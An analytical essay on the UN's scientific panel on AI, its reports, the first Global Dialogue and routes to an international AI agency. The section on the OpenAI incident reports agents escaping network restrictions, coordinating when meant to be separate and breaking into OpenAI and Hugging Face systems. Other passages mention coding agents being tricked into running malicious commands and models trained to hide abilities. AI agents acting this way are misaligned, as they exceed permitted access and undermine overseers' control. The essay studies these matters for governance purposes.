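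In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) interprets the exclusion of military uses broadly, leaving out autonomous weapons and the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where it concerns the military. The boundary is hard to draw, because a model that finds flaws in a bank's software could do the same for an army. The IAEA also deals with civilian technology, but its inspectors check that nuclear material does not go into weapons. The AI panel is not allowed to assess military uses, so a future agency that had to prevent them would get little help from its reports.

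The panel gets its money from a small group of donors. It thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation, for contributions that made its work possible. The United States and China are not among the donors it names.

### Forty members and two votes against

The Secretary-General chose 40 candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them for a term from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. They serve as individuals and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN.

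The panel's members come from 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany have two each. India and Pakistan each have one, as do Israel and Iran. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Bengio is best known for warning about losing control of AI, while Ressa told UN News (2026) that information integrity was "the core of the battle".

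The General Assembly approved the appointments to the panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The US delegation objected that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate and that governing AI was not a matter for the UN. Yet the Assembly had adopted the founding resolution without a vote less than six months earlier, and the United States had not called for one.

Taken literally, the objection is weak, since the panel governs nothing and is not allowed to recommend policies. It is stronger when applied to how UN leaders use the findings. In the UN Secretary-General's *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), António Guterres told governments that they would have less say the longer AI advanced without shared rules, and urged them, "Do not wait". A government that opposes such rules could reasonably see the panel as a step towards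 them, even if the scientists stay within their mandate.

The vote also showed that the United States cannot block the panel on its own, because the General Assembly can decide by majority. At the IPCC, which works by consensus, a few governments have delayed reports for years. However, a General Assembly majority cannot make an unwilling government use the panel's results.

### The preliminary report

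The panel first met in March 2026. It held a three-day meeting in Madrid in April and more than 60 meetings online, and published its preliminary report on 1 July. The report covers seven domains.

| Domain | Example of a finding |
|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | Progress has not slowed and may be speeding up |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | AI helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, with benefits that depended on follow-up care |
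| Economic implications | Employment fell by about 15 per cent in relative terms among young US workers in jobs exposed to AI, but Danish data show almost no effect |
| Security, systems and the environment | Attackers tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts |
| Human rights, information and democracy | False claims by AI models persuaded people as well as true ones did |
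| Cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety | Developers build and test models for only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 or more languages |
| Management, governance and reliability | Governments and companies use over 40 types of governance instrument but rarely measure whether they work |

Concerns about control of AI and the concentration of computing power recur in several domains. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which can plan and act with little supervision, will follow their instructions, and it found growing evidence that some do not. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China has 15 per cent. Most countries therefore depend on systems that they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt.

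On governance, the panel describes a shortage of independent evidence. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. The safety of AI therefore depends largely on "developer goodwill", whereas medicines and aircraft go through independent assessment. The panel also reports that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance.

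These findings support a case for outside inspection but offer governments no guidance on how to design it. The panel concedes that evidence on whether existing governance instruments work remains "thin". It could not yet give a regulator anything like the ozone treaty's measure of how much damage each chemical does.

According to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they feared politicising the panel's evidence. But in a passage on chatbots that flatter and manipulate their users, the panel writes, "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", which most readers would take as a recommendation. The panel's report also proposes a larger role for the UN, calling a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments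 and scientists. UN offices provided most of the report's support staff, though the panel had the final say over the content.

Much of this repeats the International AI Safety Report. The panel cites that report's second edition on the "evidence dilemma" that governments face and on the weakness of company safety testing. Tanner and colleagues summarised a July meeting of policy specialists, where participants thought that international discussions of AI risk were converging, partly because the two reports raised so many of the same issues. But the two reports are not independent confirmations, since one draws on the other and Bengio leads both. UNSCEAR's agreement with the American academy in 1958 had a similar weakness.

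There are still reasons to have both the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report. The UN panel gives much more space to languages, farming, children's rights and democracy, and its members come from many countries with little AI industry. The International AI Safety Report can examine the most advanced systems in greater depth. The overlap is a problem more because it takes up experts' time than because it causes confusion, and governments might welcome having a second assessment if British funding for the older report ended.

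### The first Global Dialogue

The panel presented its findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first Global Dialogue. Tanner and colleagues describe this as the first international meeting on AI to include all 193 UN members, along with companies, researchers and civil society. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting.

Governments welcomed the science but agreed less on its purpose. The European Union's representative wanted the discussions to start from credible and independent science, and warned countries against competing to lower their standards. The United States had voted against appointing the panel, but still sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to the meeting where the panel reported. She spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty.

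The written consultations before the meeting, which drew more than 1,500 submissions over six months, showed a wider difference in priorities. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. This makes it less likely that the Dialogue will soon call for a body to inspect AI developers, because many governments want better access to the technology before tighter control over it.

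The specialists who met later in July had mixed but mostly favourable views of the Dialogue. Several thought the panel's report had helped to extend the UN's discussion of AI from capacity-building to safety and security. More than one saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments in the global South to influence AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and the way forward unclear, with a change of leadership coming at the UN and rivalry between the major powers. The participants were anonymous and spoke at a single policy forum, so their views are a limited guide to what governments thought. No government is known to have changed a law or accepted a new obligation because of the report.

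The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027. The second Dialogue is due in New York that May.

### A brief on the OpenAI incident

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got past restrictions on their network access. They communicated with one another when they should have been separate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

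In its preliminary report, the panel had suggested future briefs on the environment, child safety and governance instruments, but its first brief was about this incident. It appeared on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York and two days before the Security Council discussed AI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. The brief therefore came two months after the public learned whose agents were responsible.

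The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI produced the brief very quickly for an international assessment, but released it as an "advance unedited version". The panel also did not have to establish the facts itself. According to the panel's web page for the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* used disclosures by both companies, an investigation by the AI evaluator METR, and wider research.

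METR's investigators needed OpenAI's cooperation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked on the company's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI could redact their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the cases they point out. The panel had their findings for less than four weeks before it published its own.

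Hugging Face was the only major source outside OpenAI's control, and it had disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. But a victim can usually see only what happened on its own systems. Investigators needed OpenAI's records to explain why the agents behaved as they did.

The brief therefore depended heavily on what OpenAI disclosed and on the investigators it let in. The account may still be accurate, since METR's staff could check parts of the company's story from inside and Hugging Face could have objected to errors about its own systems. But if OpenAI had refused to cooperate, the panel could have written only a much thinner brief and could not have demanded more information. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such incidents, while governments are demanding change.

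The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said that researchers had long warned of three conditions that could lead to this: a goal that conflicts with human intentions, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was, but warned that stopping this incident did not prove that people could control more capable agents.

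The panel also suggested that keeping AI safe might now be "a matter of collective security" and not only of how companies govern themselves. Collective security, the principle that states treat a threat to one as a concern for all, underlies the Security Council's work. The panel argues that a failure at one company can spread to other organisations and countries, and that no single company or government sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. This is a good argument for sharing information about incidents but a weaker one for stronger international powers, because governments can learn little from one break-in between two companies about how often such failures will cross borders or how much damage they will do.

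The brief reviews how other industries manage risk, including incident reporting in aviation, but presents these methods only as options. Its main contribution was to present governments with facts that others had uncovered, now backed by the authority of a UN panel. Lodge had expected UNSCEAR's first report, in 1958, to do the same, and that report also contained few new facts.

### Who is responsible for what AI does

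Some critics accept the panel's facts but think it blames the machines too much and the companies too little. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) ask why the panel chose this incident for its first brief and treated it as a new danger from AI agents. They see the incident as a familiar failure of secure design and oversight. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, because the company gave them a fixed goal and left harmful shortcuts open. They want more attention to liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, and less to speculation about catastrophe.

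The panel had anticipated part of this. It said the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. The brief describes words such as "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand for behaviour that follows from "deliberate corporate choices". It also explains that civil liability is difficult to apply because a court would have to decide what caused the harm and what counted as reasonable care, and because some losses may be too large for one firm to cover.

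The two explanations are also compatible, because a company can be responsible for its agents' conduct without knowing how to train them to behave differently. In that case, making it pay may encourage better containment without solving the technical problem. Tucker and colleagues make a stronger argument when they question how the panel interprets the agents' written reasoning. The brief says that agents "willingly" risked losing a reward for the benefit of the group, which attributes a motive to them despite the earlier disclaimer. An agent's written reasoning may be useful evidence of what it will do next, but may not accurately explain why.

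Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, makes a related objection to the preliminary report's definition of AI. The panel describes AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio compares this with earlier official definitions:

- In 2019 the OECD referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems that people design to operate with some autonomy.
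- In 2023 it removed both references.
- In 2024 the EU restored the idea of design in its AI Act.
- In 2026 the panel left out design again, and did not mention objectives at all.

Salvaggio fears that policies based on the new wording will overlook the people who build AI, but the rest of the report is somewhat reassuring. The panel says that the main causes of harm in online persuasion are "design and deployment decisions", a passage Salvaggio approves of, and that many important choices about AI "sit inside private firms". Its definition was meant to introduce a subject to general readers and has no legal force. The objection would matter more if negotiators copied the definition into a treaty. They would then need to define separately which companies the treaty binds, as the AI Act does with "providers".

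### Independence from governments

Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the institute, he argues that a scientific panel needs both independence and political legitimacy, though too much of one can weaken the other. Cash and colleagues found a similar trade-off in other fields.

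The IPCC and IPBES deal with this by giving governments and scientists separate roles. During the talks on the AI panel, developing countries wanted a loose link of this kind, with governments offering guidance on administration and having more say over nominations. Developed countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The negotiators could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not specify how the panel should settle its rules of procedure.

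Oweke also doubts that the panel can keep its distance from industry, because four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Another concern is that UN agencies compete for money and influence over AI. Governments did not want the UN's digital technology office to run the secretariat alone, so they asked for support from across the UN system. The office now coordinates a secretariat that includes staff from other agencies. The panel says that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve its findings.

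The panel's record so far supports the case for independence. It finished a report within four months of its first meeting, while the chemicals panel, whose member governments must agree on its rules, still has no work programme. Governments could hardly have approved a brief on the OpenAI incident line by line in two months.

Oweke's concern about legitimacy is harder to answer. The General Assembly's vote gives the panel more standing than the International AI Safety Report, but no government has accepted the panel's findings. The panel's members affirm only "broad" agreement with the preliminary report, and none has to endorse every point. A government that dislikes a conclusion can therefore reject it with few diplomatic consequences. Published rules on conflicts of interest, outside review and disagreement among members would help, and the panel could adopt them without giving governments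 control of the text. They would also partly address Tucker and colleagues' complaint about the panel's "structural opacity".

### Who could give the panel more power

The panel is on the lowest rung of the ladder of powers. Different authorities would have to act to move it higher.

| Rung | The panel now | Who could change this |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Publishes annual reports and briefs | The General Assembly, which can extend, change or end the mandate |
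| Collect data by right | Uses published research and voluntary disclosures | The General Assembly could ask states for information, but a duty on companies would need national laws, probably under a treaty |
| Set standards | May not prescribe policies | The General Assembly could allow recommendations, while binding rules would normally need a treaty |
| Inspect | Has no access to companies | Governments, by treaty or by individual consent |
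| Sanction | Has no such power | Governments by treaty, or the Security Council |

Under resolution 79/325, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. Before then, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. Those understandings will feed into the review. The panel has said that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States", but neither the panel nor the Secretary-General can give it new powers.

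The smallest useful change would be to let the panel ask governments for reports of serious AI incidents. Its brief makes a good case for this, because someone has to compare incidents across companies and countries. A majority in the General Assembly could approve the change over American objections, as it approved the panel's members. But the Assembly's resolutions do not generally bind states, and companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Without the cooperation of those two governments, the panel would have no way to obtain the most important records.

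## Proposals for an AI agency and the role they give to the scientific panels

In September 2024 a United Nations advisory body recommended in its report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, that governments create a scientific panel on AI at once and leave the question of an agency for later. The report led to the UN panel. The advisers' terms of reference had also covered the functions, form and timing of a new international agency. They concluded that the case for one with powers to monitor, verify and enforce "has not been made thus far", and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They proposed a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat instead.

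The advisers thought governments might need to reconsider if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated. They suggested three possible signs:

- the prospect of developers building AI systems that nobody can control or contain
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state
- indications that "superintelligence", AI far more capable than people, is emerging

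An agency might then set safety standards, investigate incidents, and monitor AI systems that could threaten international peace or cause grave breaches of human rights. It might also verify that states were meeting their international obligations, coordinate emergency responses, and promote peaceful uses. These functions do not include licensing models or stopping their development, so the agency would be closer to the IAEA than to a national medicines regulator.

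Governments could easily disagree about whether these conditions have been met. The OpenAI incident of 2026 supports the view that uncontrollable systems are at least a prospect, but people stopped the agents and traced them to the company. The advisers did not say who should decide when a condition had been met. They wanted the scientific panel to commission research on the question for a quarterly digest, because a government that waited for a clear threat might act too late. The General Assembly instead had the panel produce annual reports and occasional briefs, which could serve the same purpose.

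### What other proposals want from the scientists

António Guterres had been more enthusiastic about an AI agency than his advisers. In June 2023 he said he would favour one inspired by the IAEA, which he admired for combining expertise with some regulatory powers. He added that only member states could create it.

A month later, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed separate bodies for expertise and regulation. A Commission on Frontier AI, similar to the IPCC, would build scientific agreement about opportunities and risks. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Ho and colleagues expected the commission to struggle with limited evidence and attempts to politicise its work. The governance organisation would have to keep its standards up to date and persuade countries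 to join.

These different problems are a good reason for having two bodies, since a commission that also policed companies would find it harder to stay out of politics. The proposal, which Yoshua Bengio co-wrote, gives scientific consensus a role in making AI safer and spreading its benefits, but not in managing geopolitical rivalry. For that, it relies on monitoring and control of resources such as computer chips. It leaves open whether the new institutions would grow out of existing ones.

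*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed recent proposals and recommended a treaty that would give the strongest powers to national testing institutes. The treaty would cover any model whose training used more than a set amount of computation. The institutes would choose that threshold, test models during development and decide whether the risks were acceptable. If the institutes found the risks unacceptable, the countries in the treaty would have to make the developer pause.

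The scientific panels would work earlier, helping governments agree that there was a problem. Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation for several complementary reports, in which the UN panel would cover benefits and risks and the International AI Safety Report would concentrate on the risks of advanced AI. This division makes sense because the institutes already know how to test models. But they would also set the threshold and judge the results, and most belong to governments that want their own AI companies to succeed.

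Researchers also agree more on what to measure than on where to set the threshold. Most proposals in the review use the number of arithmetic operations performed in training, but their lowest thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) would give the UN panel a larger role. The conference is a Beijing-based organisation, and most contributors came from Chinese companies and research institutes, though Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the project together. The paper suggests that the panel could support a system for classifying risks and giving early warning. Experts would discuss routine risks, while the most serious would go to national representatives or even heads of government. The panel's findings would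 then affect who met and how urgently, although it still could not tell them what to do.

The World Internet Conference report also envisages a UN platform with "necessary implementation and oversight authority". Governments could gradually add binding obligations to it through conventions. The platform would build on the UN's digital technology office, not on the panel. At least five contributors to the project, including Zeng, had served on the UN advisory body that in 2024 declined to recommend an agency. Their involvement suggests that some advisers were open to stronger institutions in the longer term, but it does not commit any government to them.

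### Objections to an "IAEA for AI"

Many researchers doubt that the IAEA is a useful model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and identifies several recurring objections.

The most serious problem is that AI is hard to inspect. An inspector can weigh uranium, but a developer can copy a model to a computer in another country. The usual reply is to monitor chips instead, since training the most powerful models takes large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. This would help, but chips, unlike uranium, do not give off radiation that reveals where they are. Counting chips also does little good once a developer has published a model's parameters for anyone to download.

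Another objection is that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled most early nuclear technology. This objection is weaker, because the IAEA makes its safeguards agreements with governments, which have to give inspectors access to nuclear plants regardless of who owns them. Governments could do the same with data centres if they wanted to. It would be harder to decide what the inspectors should look for, because the same data centre can train models for medicine or for weapons.

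Critics also say that AI changes faster than international institutions can. The IAEA's thirteen-year wait for broader safeguards supports this criticism. An AI agency would need a quick way to revise its rules, and the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure might be a better model than anything in nuclear law.

Some of the works that Hatz reviewed contrast today's disagreement about AI risks with a shared alarm after the bombing of Hiroshima. But governments failed to agree on nuclear control in 1946, the year after the bombing. According to one study, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other countries getting the bomb. If that is right, an AI agreement would depend more on the United States and China finding a common interest than on everyone agreeing about the risks.

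Hatz concludes that the comparison is still useful because it shows what might fail and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This seems right, because most of the objections are reasons to design an AI agency differently. The United Nations advisers also noted that the IAEA rests on a bargain in which countries accept inspections in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. A similar bargain might appeal to the many governments that want better access to AI, but it would give the countries with the most to inspect little reason to accept inspectors, because they already have the technology.

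### Where governments and companies stand

The US government opposes a global regulator. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. When the Council met on 23 September 2026, he said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with a new global governance structure, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report. But US officials have seen some value in coordinating on "real-world harms", which might leave room for sharing information about incidents.

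France convened the 2026 meeting and invited the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to "establish common standards" for testing models and for dealing with misuse and loss of control, and to work out how to verify what models can do. Sam Altman of OpenAI warned, "We could lose control of the future to AI." The UN panel had published its brief on the OpenAI incident two days earlier, but the brief is unlikely to have prompted the meeting, because such meetings usually take weeks to arrange.

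Governments could agree on common standards without creating an agency to enforce them. In 2023, Altman and two colleagues went further and proposed an international oversight body similar to the IAEA. AI companies may sincerely fear what they are building and also want rules that bind their competitors, as American CFC producers wanted before the Montreal Protocol.

China's position is harder to interpret. It has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and says it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. At the Security Council, however, its ambassador, Fu Cong, stressed that countries should be free to choose their AI technology. He also warned against forming cliques and urged countries to promote open-source models, as China does. China's support for a UN organisation therefore does not mean it would let foreign inspectors examine its developers.

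In 2027 Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that Britain would make control of AI central to the G20's discussions and seek a single set of global standards. In 2009 the G20 created the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the financial system and was set up without a treaty. But the G20 normally works by consensus, so Britain would have to change the US position or settle for something weaker.

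The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?* notes that Guterres's successor as UN Secretary-General takes office on 1 January 2027. On 4 December 2026, Arab News' *UN still hasn’t agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported that the Security Council had eight candidates but had not agreed on one. Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN’s top job* (2026) reported that Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica came first in the latest informal poll and Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, came second.

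Of the candidates for Secretary-General, Grossi knows the most about running an inspection agency. But he is campaigning on UN reforms that observers see as favourable to President Trump. Analysts expect China and Russia to withhold their support, and either can veto him. The next Secretary-General can draw attention to the panel's work and would normally propose its new members when the current terms end.

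### Four possible routes to an agency

| Route | Who must decide | Cost | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments widen the UN panel's mandate | A majority in the General Assembly | Low | Governments and companies could still withhold information |
| A technical group tests monitoring before there is a treaty | A few governments, testing institutes and computing companies | Low for a first trial | Getting both American and Chinese participation |
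| A panel finding leads to treaty talks | Governments, which must then join the treaty | Years of negotiation and limits on developers | US opposition and disagreement about the limits |
| Governments found a separate agency and the panel advises it | The governments that would join | High | Rivalry between the countries with the leading developers |

Widening the panel's mandate would be the simplest step legally. The General Assembly could add incident reporting to the panel's work in the review that follows the second Global Dialogue in May 2027. The duplication argument that governments used against expanding UNSCEAR would have less force here, because no AI agency exists.

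The panel would need permanent staff who could handle confidential reports, and probably more money than its few donors now provide. It might also lose some of its independence. Companies might speak less freely to scientists who could later report on their conduct, and governments would have more reason to fight over who sat on the panel. Scholefield and colleagues think companies should have to report incidents, because they expect concrete evidence of harm to build support for a treaty.

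### A trial of AI monitoring

A technical group could test a monitoring system before governments agreed on any limits, as the seismologists did for the nuclear test ban. The group would need something to measure, and training computation is a good candidate because analysts can estimate it from a few figures:

*computation = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds*

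Suppose a company uses 25,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and achieves 40 per cent of that speed. Together the chips perform 10¹⁹ useful operations per second and reach a total of 10²⁶ after 116 days, or about 10 million seconds. That total is the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report. If each chip and its share of the cooling used 1.4 kilowatts, the data centre would draw 35 megawatts. Analysts could therefore check a company's report against its electricity use.

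A first trial could be much smaller:

1. Public supercomputer centres and a few cloud companies run twenty training jobs, some above and some below a trial threshold of 10²² operations. They split a few of the larger jobs between two sites and add other kinds of work as decoys.
2. They send short records of the chips and hours each customer used, with the customers' names replaced by codes. Analysts can ask for more detail, such as electricity records, when something looks odd.
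3. Analysis centres in several countries separately estimate the size of each job and decide which ones exceeded the threshold.
4. The organisers reveal the true figures and score the centres on missed jobs, false alarms, delays, errors in size and how often they agreed.

If a chip cost $2.50 an hour to rent, twenty jobs averaging 10²² operations would cost about $350,000. Staff would probably cost more, but the total would be small by the standards of international organisations. The trial would show whether the reporting system worked, but not whether analysts could find a secret data centre, because such small jobs would hardly affect electricity use or appear in satellite images. Testing that would require a later trial with large commercial sites.

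| Evidence | Who could supply it | Whose consent is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and transfers | Chipmakers, sellers and customs offices | The companies and their governments |
| Computing time used by each customer | Cloud companies | The companies, and probably their customers |
| Electricity use | Data centre operators and power companies | The companies |
| Location and growth of data centres | Commercial satellite operators | None from the country observed |
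| Test results for closed models | Developers and national institutes | The developers, and in practice their governments |
| Test results for open-weight models | Any competent laboratory | None |

The group could also ask several institutes to test the same open-weight model after the organisers had secretly trained it to hide an ability. This would show whether the institutes got similar results and could detect the deception. Scholefield and colleagues point out that small changes in how a tester words a question can greatly affect the results, so the institutes might well disagree at first, as the four seismic centres did.

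Analysts would need more than electricity records to tell whether a data centre is training a model or answering customers' questions, because the two may use similar amounts of power.

Training computation may also become a worse guide to a model's abilities. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell about tenfold every two years. At that rate, performance that requires 10²⁶ operations today would require only 10²⁴ in four years, the time the seismologists took to prepare their second test. An AI group would have to work faster and revise its threshold often.

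China's absence from the international network of testing institutes would probably be the largest political obstacle. Researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work, and three of them contributed to the World Internet Conference report, so there are candidates to invite. American participation is also uncertain, because the White House briefly objected to British testing and might object more strongly to a trial that involved China. Universities and public computing centres could start without either country's leading companies, but their results would provide little evidence of whether those companies would cooperate.

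### From a finding to a treaty

A panel could also publish a finding serious enough to prompt governments to open negotiations, as the IPCC's 1990 report helped to do for the climate. The General Assembly could start the talks by majority vote, but the resulting treaty would bind only the countries that joined. Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty they propose would be effective only if both the United States and China joined.

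Negotiators would probably need more than a finding that AI is dangerous in general, because they would have to know what to limit. Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion that testers first decide what evidence would persuade a sceptical policymaker, then design tests to produce it. One hypothetical example is a randomised trial of whether AI helps people without expertise to make a biological weapon. Researchers would have to use a harmless substitute for the weapon, and the result might not apply to the next model. But governments would learn much more from such a trial than from a model's high score on a biology exam.

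The UN panel could assess such a trial, but its mandate would not let it run one or recommend a limit. Governments might begin with a framework convention, a broad treaty to which they add detailed rules later, as they did for ozone and climate. They could then start before agreeing on a threshold, but reluctant governments could sign the convention and resist every later rule.

### A separate agency with the panel as adviser

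Governments could create an agency for their own reasons and leave the panel as it is. Ho and colleagues proposed roughly this, and UNSCEAR and the IAEA have worked this way since the 1950s. The founding governments would not need the whole UN to take part. The Financial Action Task Force began as a small group, and its standards now influence countries far beyond its membership.

One proposal in the review by Scholefield and colleagues would use trade to get a similar effect. An international organisation would certify countries that applied its safety standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This could put strong pressure on smaller countries, but it would put much less on the United States or China unless both took part. China would probably see an organisation founded by Western countries as one of the cliques that Fu criticised.

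An agency with inspectors would also be expensive. The IAEA's regular budget is more than €400 million a year, and the test ban organisation's is around $130 million. AI inspectors would need to understand systems that change every few months, and companies can pay people who can do that far more than the UN does.

The UN panel could give the new agency estimates of risk, much as UNSCEAR does for the bodies that set radiation limits. However, the agency would also need advice on confidential records, which the panel cannot access, and probably on military uses, which are outside the panel's mandate. The agency might therefore appoint its own scientists, as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has done, and treat the panel's reports as one source among several.
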